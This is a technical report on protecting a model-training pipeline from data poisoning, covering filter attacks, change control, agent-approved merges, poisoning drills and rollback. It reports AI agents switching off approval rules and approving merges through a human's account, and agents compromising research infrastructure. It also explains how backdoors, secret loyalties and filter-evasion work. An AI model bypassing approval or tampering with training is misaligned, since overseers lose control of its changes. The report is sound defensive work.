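Banerjee and Aarne describe two attacks on filters. In a swap attack, someone replaces the filter with a less accurate one. In a degradation attack, someone interferes with the filter's development, for example by poisoning its training data.

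Neither attack changes the supplier's raw dataset, so it still matches its hash. The filtered version also gets a valid signature, because the insurer signs it after filtering. Only the filter's version and settings would show the change.

A good filter forces an attacker to send far more poison. If it catches a share c of poisoned records, an attacker who needs n of them to get through must send about

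N = n / (1 − c)

For n = 250 and a delivery of 50,000 records:

| Share of poison the filter catches | Poisoned records needed | Share of the delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 25,000 | 50% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 5% |
| 50% | 500 | 1% |
| None | 250 | 0.5% |

An attacker who had to poison half a delivery would probably give up or get caught. Weakening the filter from 99% to 50% lets the attacker poison only a fiftieth as much data, which is much easier to hide.

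The formula assumes every poisoned record has the same chance of getting through. An attacker who knows the filter's rules can write records that pass, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the rules secret and dividing the filtering stages among separate teams. They acknowledge that this reduces productivity, could make the filters worse, and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole pipeline. The insurer may not have enough staff to do this.

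The insurer can more easily treat every filter edit as high-risk and show the reviewer its effect. A program would run the old and new filters on last week's deliveries and list every record whose result changed. An edit that looks routine in the code might admit several thousand more records, most of them from one supplier. If the attacker plans to send the poison later, it won't be on the list, so the insurer should also add known bad records to the test and check that the new filter rejects them.

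### xAI's unauthorised prompt change

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers on unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat published in full, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its code review for prompts. xAI did not say who had made the change or how.

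This was a failure of change control, not training-time poisoning. The edit altered the instructions Grok received when answering, and xAI described no change to Grok's weights or training data. The company could therefore fix the problem by reversing the edit, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The insurer can't undo its poisoning so easily, because seven releases have already been trained on the bad records.

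xAI had already had a warning. In February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, and Igor Babuschkin, a senior engineer there, argued that the system was working as it should. Outsiders had caught the change only after it went live, however. In a post quoted by Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Babuschkin wrote that an employee had pushed a prompt change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation.

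After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, a 24-hour monitoring team, and public copies of its prompts. Public copies are useful only if they match the prompts in use. In July 2025, xAI blamed antisemitic answers on prompt text that, according to Willison, was missing from the published history. xAI was updating that history by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates. The insurer could go further by having its live service load prompts only from the approved store and having the same program write the log entry.

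### What each control stops, and what it costs

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it | Cost in speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by two people | One person making a change alone | Two people working together, or a careless approver | Hours of waiting for a reviewer |
| Separation of duties | One person taking a change from writing to release | People sharing accounts, or an outsider's poison that everyone accepts | Handovers, and delays when someone is away |
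| Write-once storage | Edits to data after approval | Poison already in the data | Little at first, but corrections need a new copy |
| Automatic gates | Skipped steps, mismatched hashes and failed tests | Poison that passes the tests, or edits to the gate itself | Usually minutes, plus the work of maintaining the gate |

Two-person approval applies to a single change, so the same two engineers could take turns approving each other's work in every part of the pipeline. Separation of duties instead limits what each person's role allows them to do. OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying changes to prompts, reward functions and similar assets. It also suggests separate environments for preparing data and for training, so that someone who breaks into a less protected area can't reach the data used for training.

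There is little direct evidence on how much these rules slow a training pipeline. For ordinary software, which is only a rough guide, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median time to merge a human-written change had risen from about five hours to eight. That includes time spent revising the change as well as waiting for approval. Eight hours is tolerable for the insurer's weekly release but would be a serious obstacle for a team that updates its model several times a day. Banerjee and Aarne warn that the friction from controls like these discourages companies from adopting them.

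Write-once storage would have preserved the insurer's poisoned delivery for investigators but would not have kept it out. A gate would have helped only if one of its tests detected the poisoned records. Approval by a second person had the best chance of keeping them out, but only if that person had read enough of the delivery to notice them.

### Emergency changes and executive overrides

Teams under pressure may switch off their own controls. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this happened at Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software, where Manji is the technical lead. During a security fix, AI agents turned off the approval rule around individual merges. Separately, a merge script recorded failed checks as passing. Manji later compared every merge with the platform's records and found that 24 merges made after the team began working under the rule lacked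 a prior approval or a prior passing test for the exact version merged. Four of those merges never got an approval.

That comparison is worth copying because it works even if the gate failed. It took on the order of a thousand automated queries for 786 merges, so a company could run it every night. Under SLSA's rules, a lapse also breaks the claim of continuous enforcement, and the organisation can restart that claim only from a later version.

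An emergency procedure should still require approval but make it faster. The insurer could keep two people on call, let them approve a change after a shorter review, and require a full review before the next training run. It should rarely need this for training data, since it can skip a weekly release and keep the old model in service. Most emergencies will involve the live system. One person should be able to withdraw a model or restore an approved prompt, because that introduces nothing new, but two people should still have to approve new text or data before it goes into service.

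Requiring a second approver is a weaker check on executives than on junior engineers. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review their actions. Junior engineers are also a risk because they handle the data and weights directly, but they usually can't dismiss the second approver. If a chief executive asks a subordinate to approve a change, the log will show two names even though only one person made the decision.

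The insurer can reduce this risk by ensuring that no single account can override a gate. An override by an executive should need approval from someone outside that executive's chain of command, such as a board member or the head of internal audit. An alert should go to someone the executive can't fire, and an outside party should hold a copy of the log. These controls wouldn't stop an owner willing to replace everyone involved, but they would make the change hard to hide.

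### Learning continuously from users

When a company keeps training its model on users' ratings, each rating is a tiny change to the training data made by a stranger, so there is no single delivery of data to approve. Banerjee and Aarne describe how an attacker could exploit this by repeatedly drawing out biased or harmful answers and giving them a thumbs-up, without breaking into anything. OWASP adds that continuous training puts training data in the live system, where it also needs protection.

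The insurer could collect ratings for a week, freeze them as a batch and treat that batch as a delivery from an untrusted supplier. It should also limit how many ratings one account can contribute. With a limit of five a week, an attacker would need 50 accounts to get 250 poisoned ratings into one batch, though nobody knows whether a successful attack would take more or fewer than that. The insurer already trains weekly, so the delay would matter little, but a service that learns from its users within hours would lose much of the benefit of learning that quickly.

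### AI agents that write and merge changes

Approval rules rely on each account representing a person. At Bashi AI, agents had a part in at least 657 of the 786 changes merged over twelve weeks. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version (excluding those by a simple update bot) had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 (27%), the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Some approvals that agents gave through Manji's account passed on Manji's own decision, while Manji had left others to the agents. Neither Manji nor the platform recorded which were which.

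Bashi AI has only three engineers, but the same thing could happen wherever agents use employees' logins. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an approval that an agent decided on alone would not satisfy it. SLSA does let an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from review, for example to move code between repositories, provided that nobody can single-handedly influence its identity or code. A coding agent fits that exemption poorly because its behaviour depends on the text it reads, and in a data pipeline that text may come from an attacker.

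Agents' work in public software projects also gets little visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes proposed to popular projects on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. About 61% had no recorded review, and about 84% had no visible review by a human. This may reflect open-source habits more than attitudes to AI, because in projects that received proposals from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' proposals and 31% of the people's.

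A company could have a second AI review changes, which is fast and cheap. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found AI reviews on 8.8% of about 2.8 million agent-written pull requests. In 84% of those cases, the product that wrote the change also reviewed it. This protects poorly against a poisoned model, since two copies of the same model could have the same backdoor.

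Human reviewers report being stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 61.1% demanded more evidence for AI-written code. The share who would block a change if they still had doubts rose from 19.4% for human-written code to 43.9% for AI-written code. But reviewers may not act as they report. In an experiment with 385 developers that the paper also discusses, labelling code as AI-written had no clear effect on whether they accepted it. They did accept more faulty changes when the code was complex, which is a reason to keep agents' changes small.

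Agents may also make changes that nobody asked for. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developer's, could tamper with the training of its successor. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure without human direction, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

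The insurer should give each agent its own account, with permission to propose changes but not to approve them or edit the gates. People could approve changes with a physical security key, which an agent can't press. Two people need to review any change an agent writes, because the author no longer counts as one of the two. The insurer should also keep the agents' session transcripts, which the coding tool deletes after about 30 days. Manji needed them to find out which approvals agents had submitted. By the time the insurer discovered the poison, more than six weeks after it entered, the week 10 transcripts would have been gone.

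Human approval limits how much work agents can do. Manji cites Anthropic's report that it merges more than 30,000 changes a day. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 625 people eight hours. The insurer makes far fewer changes. It could let automatic gates approve agents' edits to documentation and page layout, but it should keep human approval for filters, evaluation sets and any code that selects training data.

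## Setting expectations for adversarial tests

The insurer's change control depends on filters, human reviewers and automatic gates, but the insurer can't know how much poison these catch until it deliberately sends some through. To learn anything from such a test, it must first decide what result would count as a failure.

### Writing an expectation that can fail

Companies often report that a model "was red-teamed", meaning that people acting as attackers tried to make it misbehave. Regardless of what the testers found, the statement is true whether two people typed rude questions for an afternoon or twenty specialists spent a month with the training data.

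An expectation that can fail has six parts. For the insurer's data filter, they might be:

| Part | The insurer's expectation |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker assumed | An employee of a supplier, who can alter records but hasn't seen the filter's rules |
| Asset attacked | The filter version now in use, identified by its hash |
| Access given to testers | Old deliveries and the format rules, but not the filter's code |
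| Measure | How many of 200 planted bad records the filter rejects, and how many of 2,000 vetted clean ones |
| Threshold | At least 189 bad records rejected, and at most 10 clean ones |
| On failure | No training on new deliveries until the owner fixes the filter and it passes with fresh planted records |

The limit on clean records is there because a filter that rejected everything would catch all the poison.

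A pass applies only to the kind of attacker described in the attacker row. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, mentions press reports that a ByteDance intern sabotaged model training by altering code. Such an attacker bypasses the filter, so the insurer needs a separate expectation for insiders.

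The access row matters just as much. The auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment detected nothing until they knew which politician the model favoured. A report that auditors found no secret loyalty would mean little unless it also included what the auditors had known.

Teams are most likely to skip the last row. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, found that testing usually comes after development is complete. Findings are then hard to act on, which puts unspoken limits on what testers can challenge. One interviewee's team got into the systems behind a weather-prediction product and paused its sensors, and the defenders could not fix the flaw. The insurer can avoid some of this pressure by testing filters before training starts, when a failed test means skipping at most one weekly release.

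### Measuring a filter with planted records

Banerjee and Aarne recommend canary testing, planting known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. They suggest it mainly to detect tampering, since a filter that suddenly lets the samples through may have been swapped. It also measures how well the filter works.

Suppose the testers hide 200 bad records in a copy of an old delivery, and the filter rejects 190 of them. The measured catch rate is 95%, but another 200 records of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different count. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this uncertainty, gives a range for the true rate:

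(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.95, n = 200 and z = 1.96 (for 95% confidence), the range is 91.0% to 97.3%. Even a perfect score of 100 out of 100 leaves some doubt, because the same formula gives a range of 96.3% to 100%.

A range of six percentage points is wide here, because the share of an attacker's records that gets through the filter could be anywhere from 2.7% to 9%. To get 250 records through, an attacker would have to send about 9,100 at the lower rate and 2,800 at the higher one.

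The threshold of 189 in the table comes from the same formula and is the lowest count out of 200 for which the whole range stays above 90%. Requiring the filter to catch 95% of the planted records would work badly, because a filter whose true rate was exactly 95% would fail about 42% of the time by chance. Showing that a filter catches at least 99% takes more records, as it would have to catch 299 out of 299.

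Planted records can test human reviewers too, and this matters because random reading is a weak defence. If a reviewer reads n of the insurer's 2,000,000 records, the chance of meeting at least one of the 250 poisoned ones is about

1 − (1 − 250/2,000,000)ⁿ

A sample of 1,000 records has a 12% chance of including at least one poisoned record. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 24,000 records, or 67 hours of reading at ten seconds each. If the insurer already suspects one delivery of 50,000 records, reading about 600 of them gives the same chance. Without that suspicion, it would have to read 600 from each of the 40 deliveries, again 24,000 in total.

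These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned record they read. A reviewer who recognises only half of them would have to read about 48,000 records for the same 95% chance. The insurer can estimate the share its reviewers actually recognise by planting poisoned records in their samples.

A large test every few months could miss a filter that someone swapped last week, so the insurer should also plant a few records in every week's live deliveries. With 20 planted records a week and an alarm at four or more misses, a filter with a 95% catch rate would set off a false alarm in about 1.6% of weeks, or less than once a year. If someone had weakened the filter to a 50% catch rate, the alarm would fail to sound in only about one week in 800.

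### A poisoning drill on a small model

A poisoning drill is an exercise in which an organisation plants known, harmless poison in a test copy of its own pipeline. It follows the poison past the filter, through training and the release tests, and into the lineage records. The insurer could run one like this:

1. Engineers copy the import program, filters, training code and release tests, and substitute a model of about 1 billion parameters for the usual 8 billion.
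2. Testers choose a trigger and a harmless response. For example, whenever a claim mentions an invented garage, the model ends its summary with the words "reviewed in full". They write records that teach this and submit them under one supplier's name.
3. Engineers train two models on the same data, one with the planted records and one without.
4. The testers, who know the trigger, check that the backdoor works.
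5. The release team, who don't know it, run their usual tests on both models and pick the one they think is poisoned.
6. The testers show one strange answer to the staff who keep the lineage records, and ask which delivery caused it and which other models learned from that delivery.

If nobody checks that the backdoor works, the release team could find nothing either because their tests are poor or because there was nothing to find. Reese and colleagues ran this kind of check when they built test models. In one round with language models, they accepted a poisoned model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time and the model still did well enough on a general-knowledge test.

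The amount of poisoned data needed depends on the behaviour. When Lamerton and Roger taught a 7-billion-parameter model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, the backdoor began to work after about 640 examples and worked every time by 896. Teaching a model a secret loyalty, a much more complicated behaviour, took them a training file of about 60,000 conversations. The insurer could start with 1,000 planted records and reduce the number in later drills. The smaller drills would give it some evidence on whether 250 records are enough to poison a model trained on its kind of data.

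The clean twin from step 3 shows how often the release team would raise a false alarm. Lamerton and Roger found that results can be misleading without one. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances that activated the loyalty, their smallest poisoned model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of 20 audits, while the untouched version of the same model gave them in 70% of audits.

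A release team that guesses will pick the right model half the time, so a single drill proves little. Small models take little compute to train, so the insurer could make five pairs, each with a different trigger. The chance of guessing all five correctly is 1 in 32. The insurer could reasonably expect the team to pick the right model in all five pairs, and the lineage staff to name the right delivery and every affected model within one working day.

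The drill is a much better test of the staff, the release tests and the records than of the production model. Studies conflict on whether larger models are easier or harder to poison, so the insurer shouldn't assume that a dose that fails on a 1-billion-parameter model would also fail on one with 8 billion.

Testers also have to choose how much help to give the attackers. Banerjee and Aarne would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then take these away in later rounds to see how much protection the defenders need. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, suggests the opposite order. The defenders fix their methods, the attackers get more and more access until they succeed, and the defenders then change their methods in response. Both approaches are meant to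 find the point at which the attackers start to win. An insurer that can run only one or two drills a year would do better to start with a realistic supplier as the attacker, because an attacker with full access would almost certainly succeed and teach the insurer little.

### Comparing each release with its predecessor

Each week, the insurer can run the same prompts through the new release and the previous one and look for answers that got worse. Using the same prompts removes a lot of noise. Suppose that out of 3,000 prompts, 40 answers got worse and 20 got better. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur a little over 1% of the time, so someone should read the 40 answers before the release goes out.

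The insurer makes 52 of these comparisons a year. An alarm that went off by chance 5% of the time would hold up two or three clean releases a year, and staff would learn to ignore it. At 1%, it would hold up one about every two years.

For serious failures, such as approving an obviously fraudulent claim, the insurer would want none at all. If 3,000 prompts produce no failures, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

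(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of prompts.

That limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested, and only if the testers drew them at random from the requests the model will receive. It doesn't cover a trigger that nobody tried. If the trigger appears in one request in a million, 3,000 random prompts have about a 0.3% chance of including it. An attacker can reduce that chance to zero by not using the trigger until after the tests.

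Comparisons on ordinary prompts can also look reassuring when the model is badly compromised. On ordinary conversations, the predictions of Lamerton and Roger's models differed from those of the original models by less than 0.006 nats on average, where 0 means identical predictions. This overstates how closely the insurer's supplier could match the original model, because the experimenters controlled the training and penalised the model for drifting, which a supplier who only contributes records can't do.

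A backdoor that the model has only partly learned may be easier to notice. Early in training, Lamerton and Roger's fixed-phrase backdoor also activated on up to 21% of inputs without the phrase. After 16,000 examples, this fell to 1%. At that rate, 3,000 prompts without the phrase would still produce about 30 abnormal answers, though someone would have to recognise them as abnormal.

The insurer could improve its chances of finding a backdoor by taking test prompts from the new training records, because the poisoned records contain the trigger. A random sample of 3,000 of the 2,000,000 records has a 31% chance of including a poisoned one, and a sample of 24,000 has a 95% chance. If the previous release is clean, it would answer a prompt from a poisoned record normally, while the new release might not. This follows from how backdoors work, but it needs testing. Many answers will also differ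 because training is supposed to change them.

As when comparing weights, the previous release is a useful reference only if it is clean, and from week 11 the insurer's was not. So the insurer should also compare every release with a fixed older one, which would reveal slow changes too. A model that gets worse by half a percentage point a week might pass every weekly test and still be 3.5 points worse after seven weeks.

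### Keeping planted poison out of production

Testing the filter on a copy is safe, but it can't show whether someone has replaced the filter in the live system. The weekly canaries therefore have to go through the live filter, and at a 95% catch rate, about one in 20 will get past it.

A second program should therefore remove the planted records that remain after filtering, and training should start only if the numbers rejected and removed add up to the number planted. If the testers planted 20 records and the filter rejected 19, the removal program must find exactly one. It can recognise planted records by their hashes, including a hash of each record in standard form in case an earlier step reformatted it. The records shouldn't carry a visible label, because staff or the filter could learn to look for it. The planted behaviour should also be harmless, in case a planted record reaches training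 by mistake.

A drill needs stronger separation because it produces poisoned models as well as poisoned records. It should run in a separate area with its own accounts and no permission to write to production storage. OWASP notes that AI development environments usually contain real and sensitive data. A copy of the insurer's pipeline would contain customers' claims unless the engineers replaced them with invented ones.

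Afterwards, the insurer has to dispose of the checkpoints, caches and backups as well as the records. NSA advises organisations to erase drives securely before reusing or retiring them, by overwriting the data, erasing the storage blocks or using cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to encrypted data. Cryptographic erasure suits a drill well because, if engineers encrypt everything in the drill area with one key from the start, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten ones. The hashes of the planted records and models should stay in the append-only log so that production systems can keep rejecting those records and models.

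### Who should test, and who should know

The people who build a filter are poorly placed to test it because they tend to plant the kinds of poison they have already thought of. They may also be under pressure for the filter to pass. One red-teamer in *Organization Matters* described a running joke that the product director and the red team are always on opposing sides. The insurer's testers should report to someone who isn't responsible for the release date, such as the head of internal audit.

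Banerjee and Aarne would split the work between two teams of specialists, because people who are good at breaking into networks often know little about machine learning, and vice versa. One team would try to reach the training data, while the other would assume it already had access and try to poison a model. A company of the insurer's size may have neither kind of specialist and would probably have to hire outsiders, who would need time to learn the pipeline but would have less reason to be lenient.

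TrojAI shows how to keep a test secret. Research teams sent their detectors to NIST, the US standards agency, which ran them on hidden models inside machines with no internet connection. Reese and colleagues rejected sending the test models to the teams, because people could then have inspected the models by hand and learned about the backdoors. They also limited how often a team could submit, to avoid overloading the system. Such a limit also helps keep the test secret, because a team can learn a little about it from every score.

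The insurer can do something similar on a smaller scale. One person outside the model team keeps the list of planted records and enters its hash in the append-only log before the test. Afterwards, anyone can use the hash to check that nobody removed the records that went undetected. Staff should know that tests happen but not when, since a test announced in advance measures how well people work when they expect it.

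How often to repeat each test depends on what could make its last result out of date. The insurer should repeat the 200-record test whenever someone edits the filter, and compare releases every week. A full drill takes more work, so twice a year is reasonable, plus one after any major change to the pipeline. Exercises in restoring an old release belong with the rollback plan.

### Attackers who adapt

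A filter's score on a fixed set of planted records becomes less meaningful over time, because engineers fix the failures they are shown. The filter gets better at catching those records and perhaps at nothing else. *Organization Matters* describes a narrow test outside data poisoning. A government invited a specialist to test its chatbot, and the specialist worked from a supplied list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. A system can pass such a test by blocking the listed terms.

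TrojAI's detectors showed the same weakness. Reese and colleagues ran detectors built for one round of image models on models from other rounds, and several that had done well on their own round did poorly on the others. Some teams' later detectors generalised better. In a test with language models, four detectors had perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round of question-answering models, the drop was smaller, with a median of less than 0.05 in AUROC.

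The problem is worse if the attacker has a private copy of the filter. Suppose the filter catches 95% of the attacker's drafts. Without a copy, the attacker must send about 5,000 poisoned records to get 250 through, and the insurer has a good chance of noticing the other 4,750. With a copy, the attacker can test about 5,000 drafts privately and send only the 250 that pass. The filter then catches none of the records sent, although it still catches 95% in the insurer's test.

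Forethought therefore includes a stage in which the attackers can test their data against the defenders' filter as often as they like. If the attackers win this way, the result suggests restricting who knows how the filter works. Secrecy won't help against every attack, however. Banerjee and Aarne cite the Phantom Transfer technique, whose poisoned datasets got past defenders who knew exactly what the attack was targeting.

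The insurer should keep two scores for the filter. The first is the catch rate on a fixed set of test records, which shows whether the filter has got worse since last month. The second is the catch rate on new records made by testers who have had, say, a week to practise against a copy of the filter. This second score will usually be much lower, but it is the better guide to how the filter would do against a determined attacker.

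### Published exercises

Few organisations have published a poisoning drill on their own production pipeline. The best evidence comes from researchers who built realistic substitutes.

TrojAI was the largest of these. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and tested detectors on hidden models over several years. But the programme dealt only with finished models and did not look for poisoned training data. Most of the models were small by current standards. The largest had 9 billion parameters, and one of the language-model rounds had only 24 models.

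*Malice in Agentland* (2025) comes closer to a drill because it poisoned the process that produces an AI agent. The researchers tried three routes: adding bad examples to the training data, starting from a model that already had a backdoor, and tampering with the environment in which the examples were collected. When they poisoned the data directly, the agents completed as many tasks as clean ones, so a company that monitored only task success would not have noticed the poisoning. The insurer's release tests would have the same problem if they measured only how well the model handles claims. The researchers also tried four off-the-shelf safety filters on the poisoned data, but the filters were inadequate for detecting it.

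Lamerton and Roger's experiment also included poisoning data, training a model on it and auditing the model. They describe an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which one team trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to find them. Examining the models' internal workings recovered some of the objectives, but asking the models about them never worked under realistic conditions.

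None of these exercises tested whether staff could trace the poison back to its source, so there is little evidence of how well lineage records work during an incident. Larger exercises are mostly still proposals. In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono asks the US government for 250 million dollars for a pilot in which one team would try harmless, detectable poisoning of AI companies' data sources and another would try to stop it. The pilot is modelled on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which NSA staff used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US military networks and critical infrastructure, and found the defences inadequate.

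A drill on pre-training would be harder to design than the insurer's. Banerjee and Aarne say they are uncertain how to run one, because later training may remove the planted behaviour, and a backdoor that survived could force the company to restart an extremely expensive training run. They would use isolated copies of the pipeline instead, though they aren't confident that these are realistic enough. The insurer has less to worry about, because its fine-tuning runs are short and it can discard a poisoned copy.

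## Preparing a rollback and testing it

The insurer's reviews and tests did not stop the 250 poisoned records. Once the insurer learns about them, it has to return to a version of its service that was never trained on them. How quickly it can do so depends mostly on what it saved and how it arranged its training before the poisoned records arrived.

### The options, from quickest to slowest

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. Each of the insurer's weekly training runs takes 40.

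| Option | What the insurer needs beforehand | Cost | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch to an earlier release | A complete, working copy of the week 9 release | Hours of staff time, almost no computing | The model is seven weeks out of date and lacks recent fixes |
| Remove an adapter | An unchanged base model, with all fine-tuning in a separate file | Minutes | The service loses everything the adapter learned, and the base model may itself be poisoned |
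| Retrain one part of a partitioned model | A model split into ten parts from the start, with each supplier in only one part | 28 GPU-hours | Lower accuracy, and any poison outside that part |
| Restore a clean checkpoint and replay | The week 9 training state, and the data, code and settings for weeks 10 to 16 | 280 GPU-hours | Any poison the investigators missed |
| Retrain everything | All the data since week 1, and a base model the insurer trusts | 640 GPU-hours | Poison in the base model, or any the investigators missed |

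The insurer could combine these by putting the week 9 release into service on the day of the discovery, then replaying the seven later runs in the background to recover what the model learned from them. At 40 GPU-hours each, the runs would take 280 GPU-hours. They have to happen in order, which would take about 35 hours on eight processors. If the insurer can't wait that long, it could train the week 9 release on the week 16 data alone, which takes 40 GPU-hours but leaves out six weeks of records.

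Removing an adapter works only for a company that keeps its fine-tuning separate from the base model. If the insurer had trained one adapter and updated it every week, the week 16 adapter would contain the poison from week 10. Removing it would leave the plain base model, which wasn't trained on the insurer's claims, so the insurer would still want the week 9 adapter. Stacking a new adapter on the old ones every week wouldn't solve this, because the insurer would have trained six more adapters on top of the week 10 one, and nobody could predict how they would behave if it were removed.

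Retraining everything means repeating all 16 weekly runs from the downloaded base model. The insurer would do this if it had no clean checkpoint or couldn't tell when the poisoning began. If it suspected the base model, it would also have to find another one, and its old training settings might not suit the replacement.

### How long to keep old releases

Many teams keep a fixed number of old releases and delete the rest automatically. Suppose the insurer keeps the four releases before the current one and discovers the poison just after the week 16 release. The old releases it still has are from weeks 12 to 15, and all four contain the backdoor.

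Let E be the week of the first poisoned release and D the week of the latest release at the time of discovery. The last clean release is the one from week E − 1, so the number of previous releases to keep, k, must satisfy

k ≥ D − (E − 1)

For the insurer, k ≥ 16 − 9 = 7.

| Previous releases kept | Oldest one available | Clean? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Week 12 | No |
| 6 | Week 10 | No |
| 7 | Week 9 | Yes |
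| 13 | Week 3 | Yes |

The same rule works in units of time. The last clean release is always older than the poison, by up to one release interval. To be safe, a company therefore needs

retention > dwell time + one release interval + time to respond

The last term is included because automatic deletion continues during an investigation. If the insurer keeps exactly seven previous releases, publishing the week 17 release deletes the week 9 release. When poisoning is suspected, the first step should therefore be to suspend all deletion.

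The insurer can't know the dwell time in advance. In *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026) warn that people often discover attacks on industrial control systems weeks or months after they happen, and that by then the clean checkpoint may have expired or the attacker may have tampered with it. A copy in write-once storage, with its hash in the append-only log, protects against tampering.

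The insurer could reasonably keep every full training state for 26 weeks, since 26 of them take only about 3 TB. Of the releases older than that, it could keep every fourth. If the poison were more than 26 weeks old, the nearest clean copy might then be three weeks older than the ideal one, and the replay would need up to three extra runs, or 120 GPU-hours. The insurer would also need to keep the training data for the weeks in between, but at 4 GB a week that is the smallest part of the archive.

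### Replaying training without the poison

Unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Haider and colleagues treat checkpoint rollback as exact unlearning because it yields a model that could have come from training without the attack. Approximate unlearning edits the poisoned weights instead and does not guarantee such a model.

Researchers tested rollback on small neural networks that control electric-vehicle chargers and solar inverters. During 50 rounds of training, a simulated attacker replaced the correct outputs with dangerous ones, such as charging at full power whatever the state of the grid. The researchers then restored the checkpoint from just before the attack and repeated those 50 rounds with clean data.

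The poisoned controllers broke a physical limit on 34.2% of test inputs, the restored ones on 2.8%, and controllers that had never been attacked on 0.8%. The restored controllers probably did worse than the unattacked ones because they had completed about 950 rounds of training, compared with 3,000. In a simulated day on a power grid, the two performed almost exactly alike.

Restoring the charging controller took two seconds, while retraining one part of a partitioned version took 39. But the comparison is skewed towards rollback, because the attack ended just as the controller went into service and there was no later training to repeat. The insurer has to repeat the poisoned run and six later ones.

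For most purposes, the insurer can replay training without the 250 records and accept slightly different weights. Exact replay is more demanding, but it lets other people check the result. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) sets out what exact replay requires for language models.

Simply training on "the data without the bad records" doesn't define a single model. If the insurer deletes a record and closes the gap, every later record moves up one place, which changes the batches and therefore the weights. Abdullah X instead keeps the original schedule and leaves the deleted records' places empty:

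1. During the original training, the program logs which records went into each small batch and in what order, together with the random seed, the learning rate and the point at which the weights changed.
2. After a deletion request, the program finds the first training step that used any of the unwanted records and loads the latest checkpoint from before that step.
3. It builds a new copy of the dataset without those records.
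4. It repeats the training from the log. Wherever an unwanted record used to be, it inserts a dummy text with a weight of zero, which has no effect on what the model learns.
5. If a step contained nothing but unwanted records, it skips the weight update.

To test the method, Abdullah X ran step 4 twice. The first run used the full dataset and gave the unwanted records zero weight, while the second used the dataset with those records deleted. The two runs produced bit-for-bit identical models for networks of 160 million, 1.2 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The optimizer's running averages also matched, which matters to the insurer because it will continue training from the result. For the largest model, the log took 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for one checkpoint.

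These results come from training on a single graphics processor with fixed software. Splitting the work across several processors makes the order of additions vary more, and Abdullah X has not shown that replay stays exact then. The insurer would probably have to split its training, because its model is nearly three times the size of the largest one tested. The two runs also shared most of their code, so both could contain the same unnoticed mistake.

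Exact replay didn't save much time either. Removing a random 5% of the records from the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training took 3,136 seconds, and the original training had taken 3,183. If m unwanted records are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the average share of the run that has to be repeated is about

m / (m + 1)

One poisoned record means repeating half the run on average, 20 mean repeating 95% of it, and 250 mean repeating 99.6%. With 250, the first poisoned record would typically appear around position 8,000 of the insurer's 2,000,000, which is step 40 of 10,000. Checkpoints saved partway through the week 10 run would be almost useless, so the insurer might as well start from the end of week 9.

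Replaying a run with nothing removed may be the most useful part of the method for the insurer. The result should have the same hash as the original release, as it did for all three of Abdullah X's models. If it doesn't, the insurer learns before an emergency that its log, software or data is incomplete.

A replay can also bring back the backdoor. Some of the records from weeks 11 to 16 may have come from the poisoned releases, for example if the insurer used its model to label claims or to write practice examples. The insurer has to leave those records out along with the original 250.

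### Splitting a model so that less needs retraining

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed arranging training in advance so that removing a record affects only part of the system. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

- Sharded: the company divides its data into separate parts, or shards, and trains one model on each.
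- Isolated: the models never exchange information during training.
- Sliced: within each shard, training adds the data a slice at a time and saves a checkpoint before each addition.
- Aggregated: when a question comes in, every model answers and the system combines the answers, for example by majority vote.

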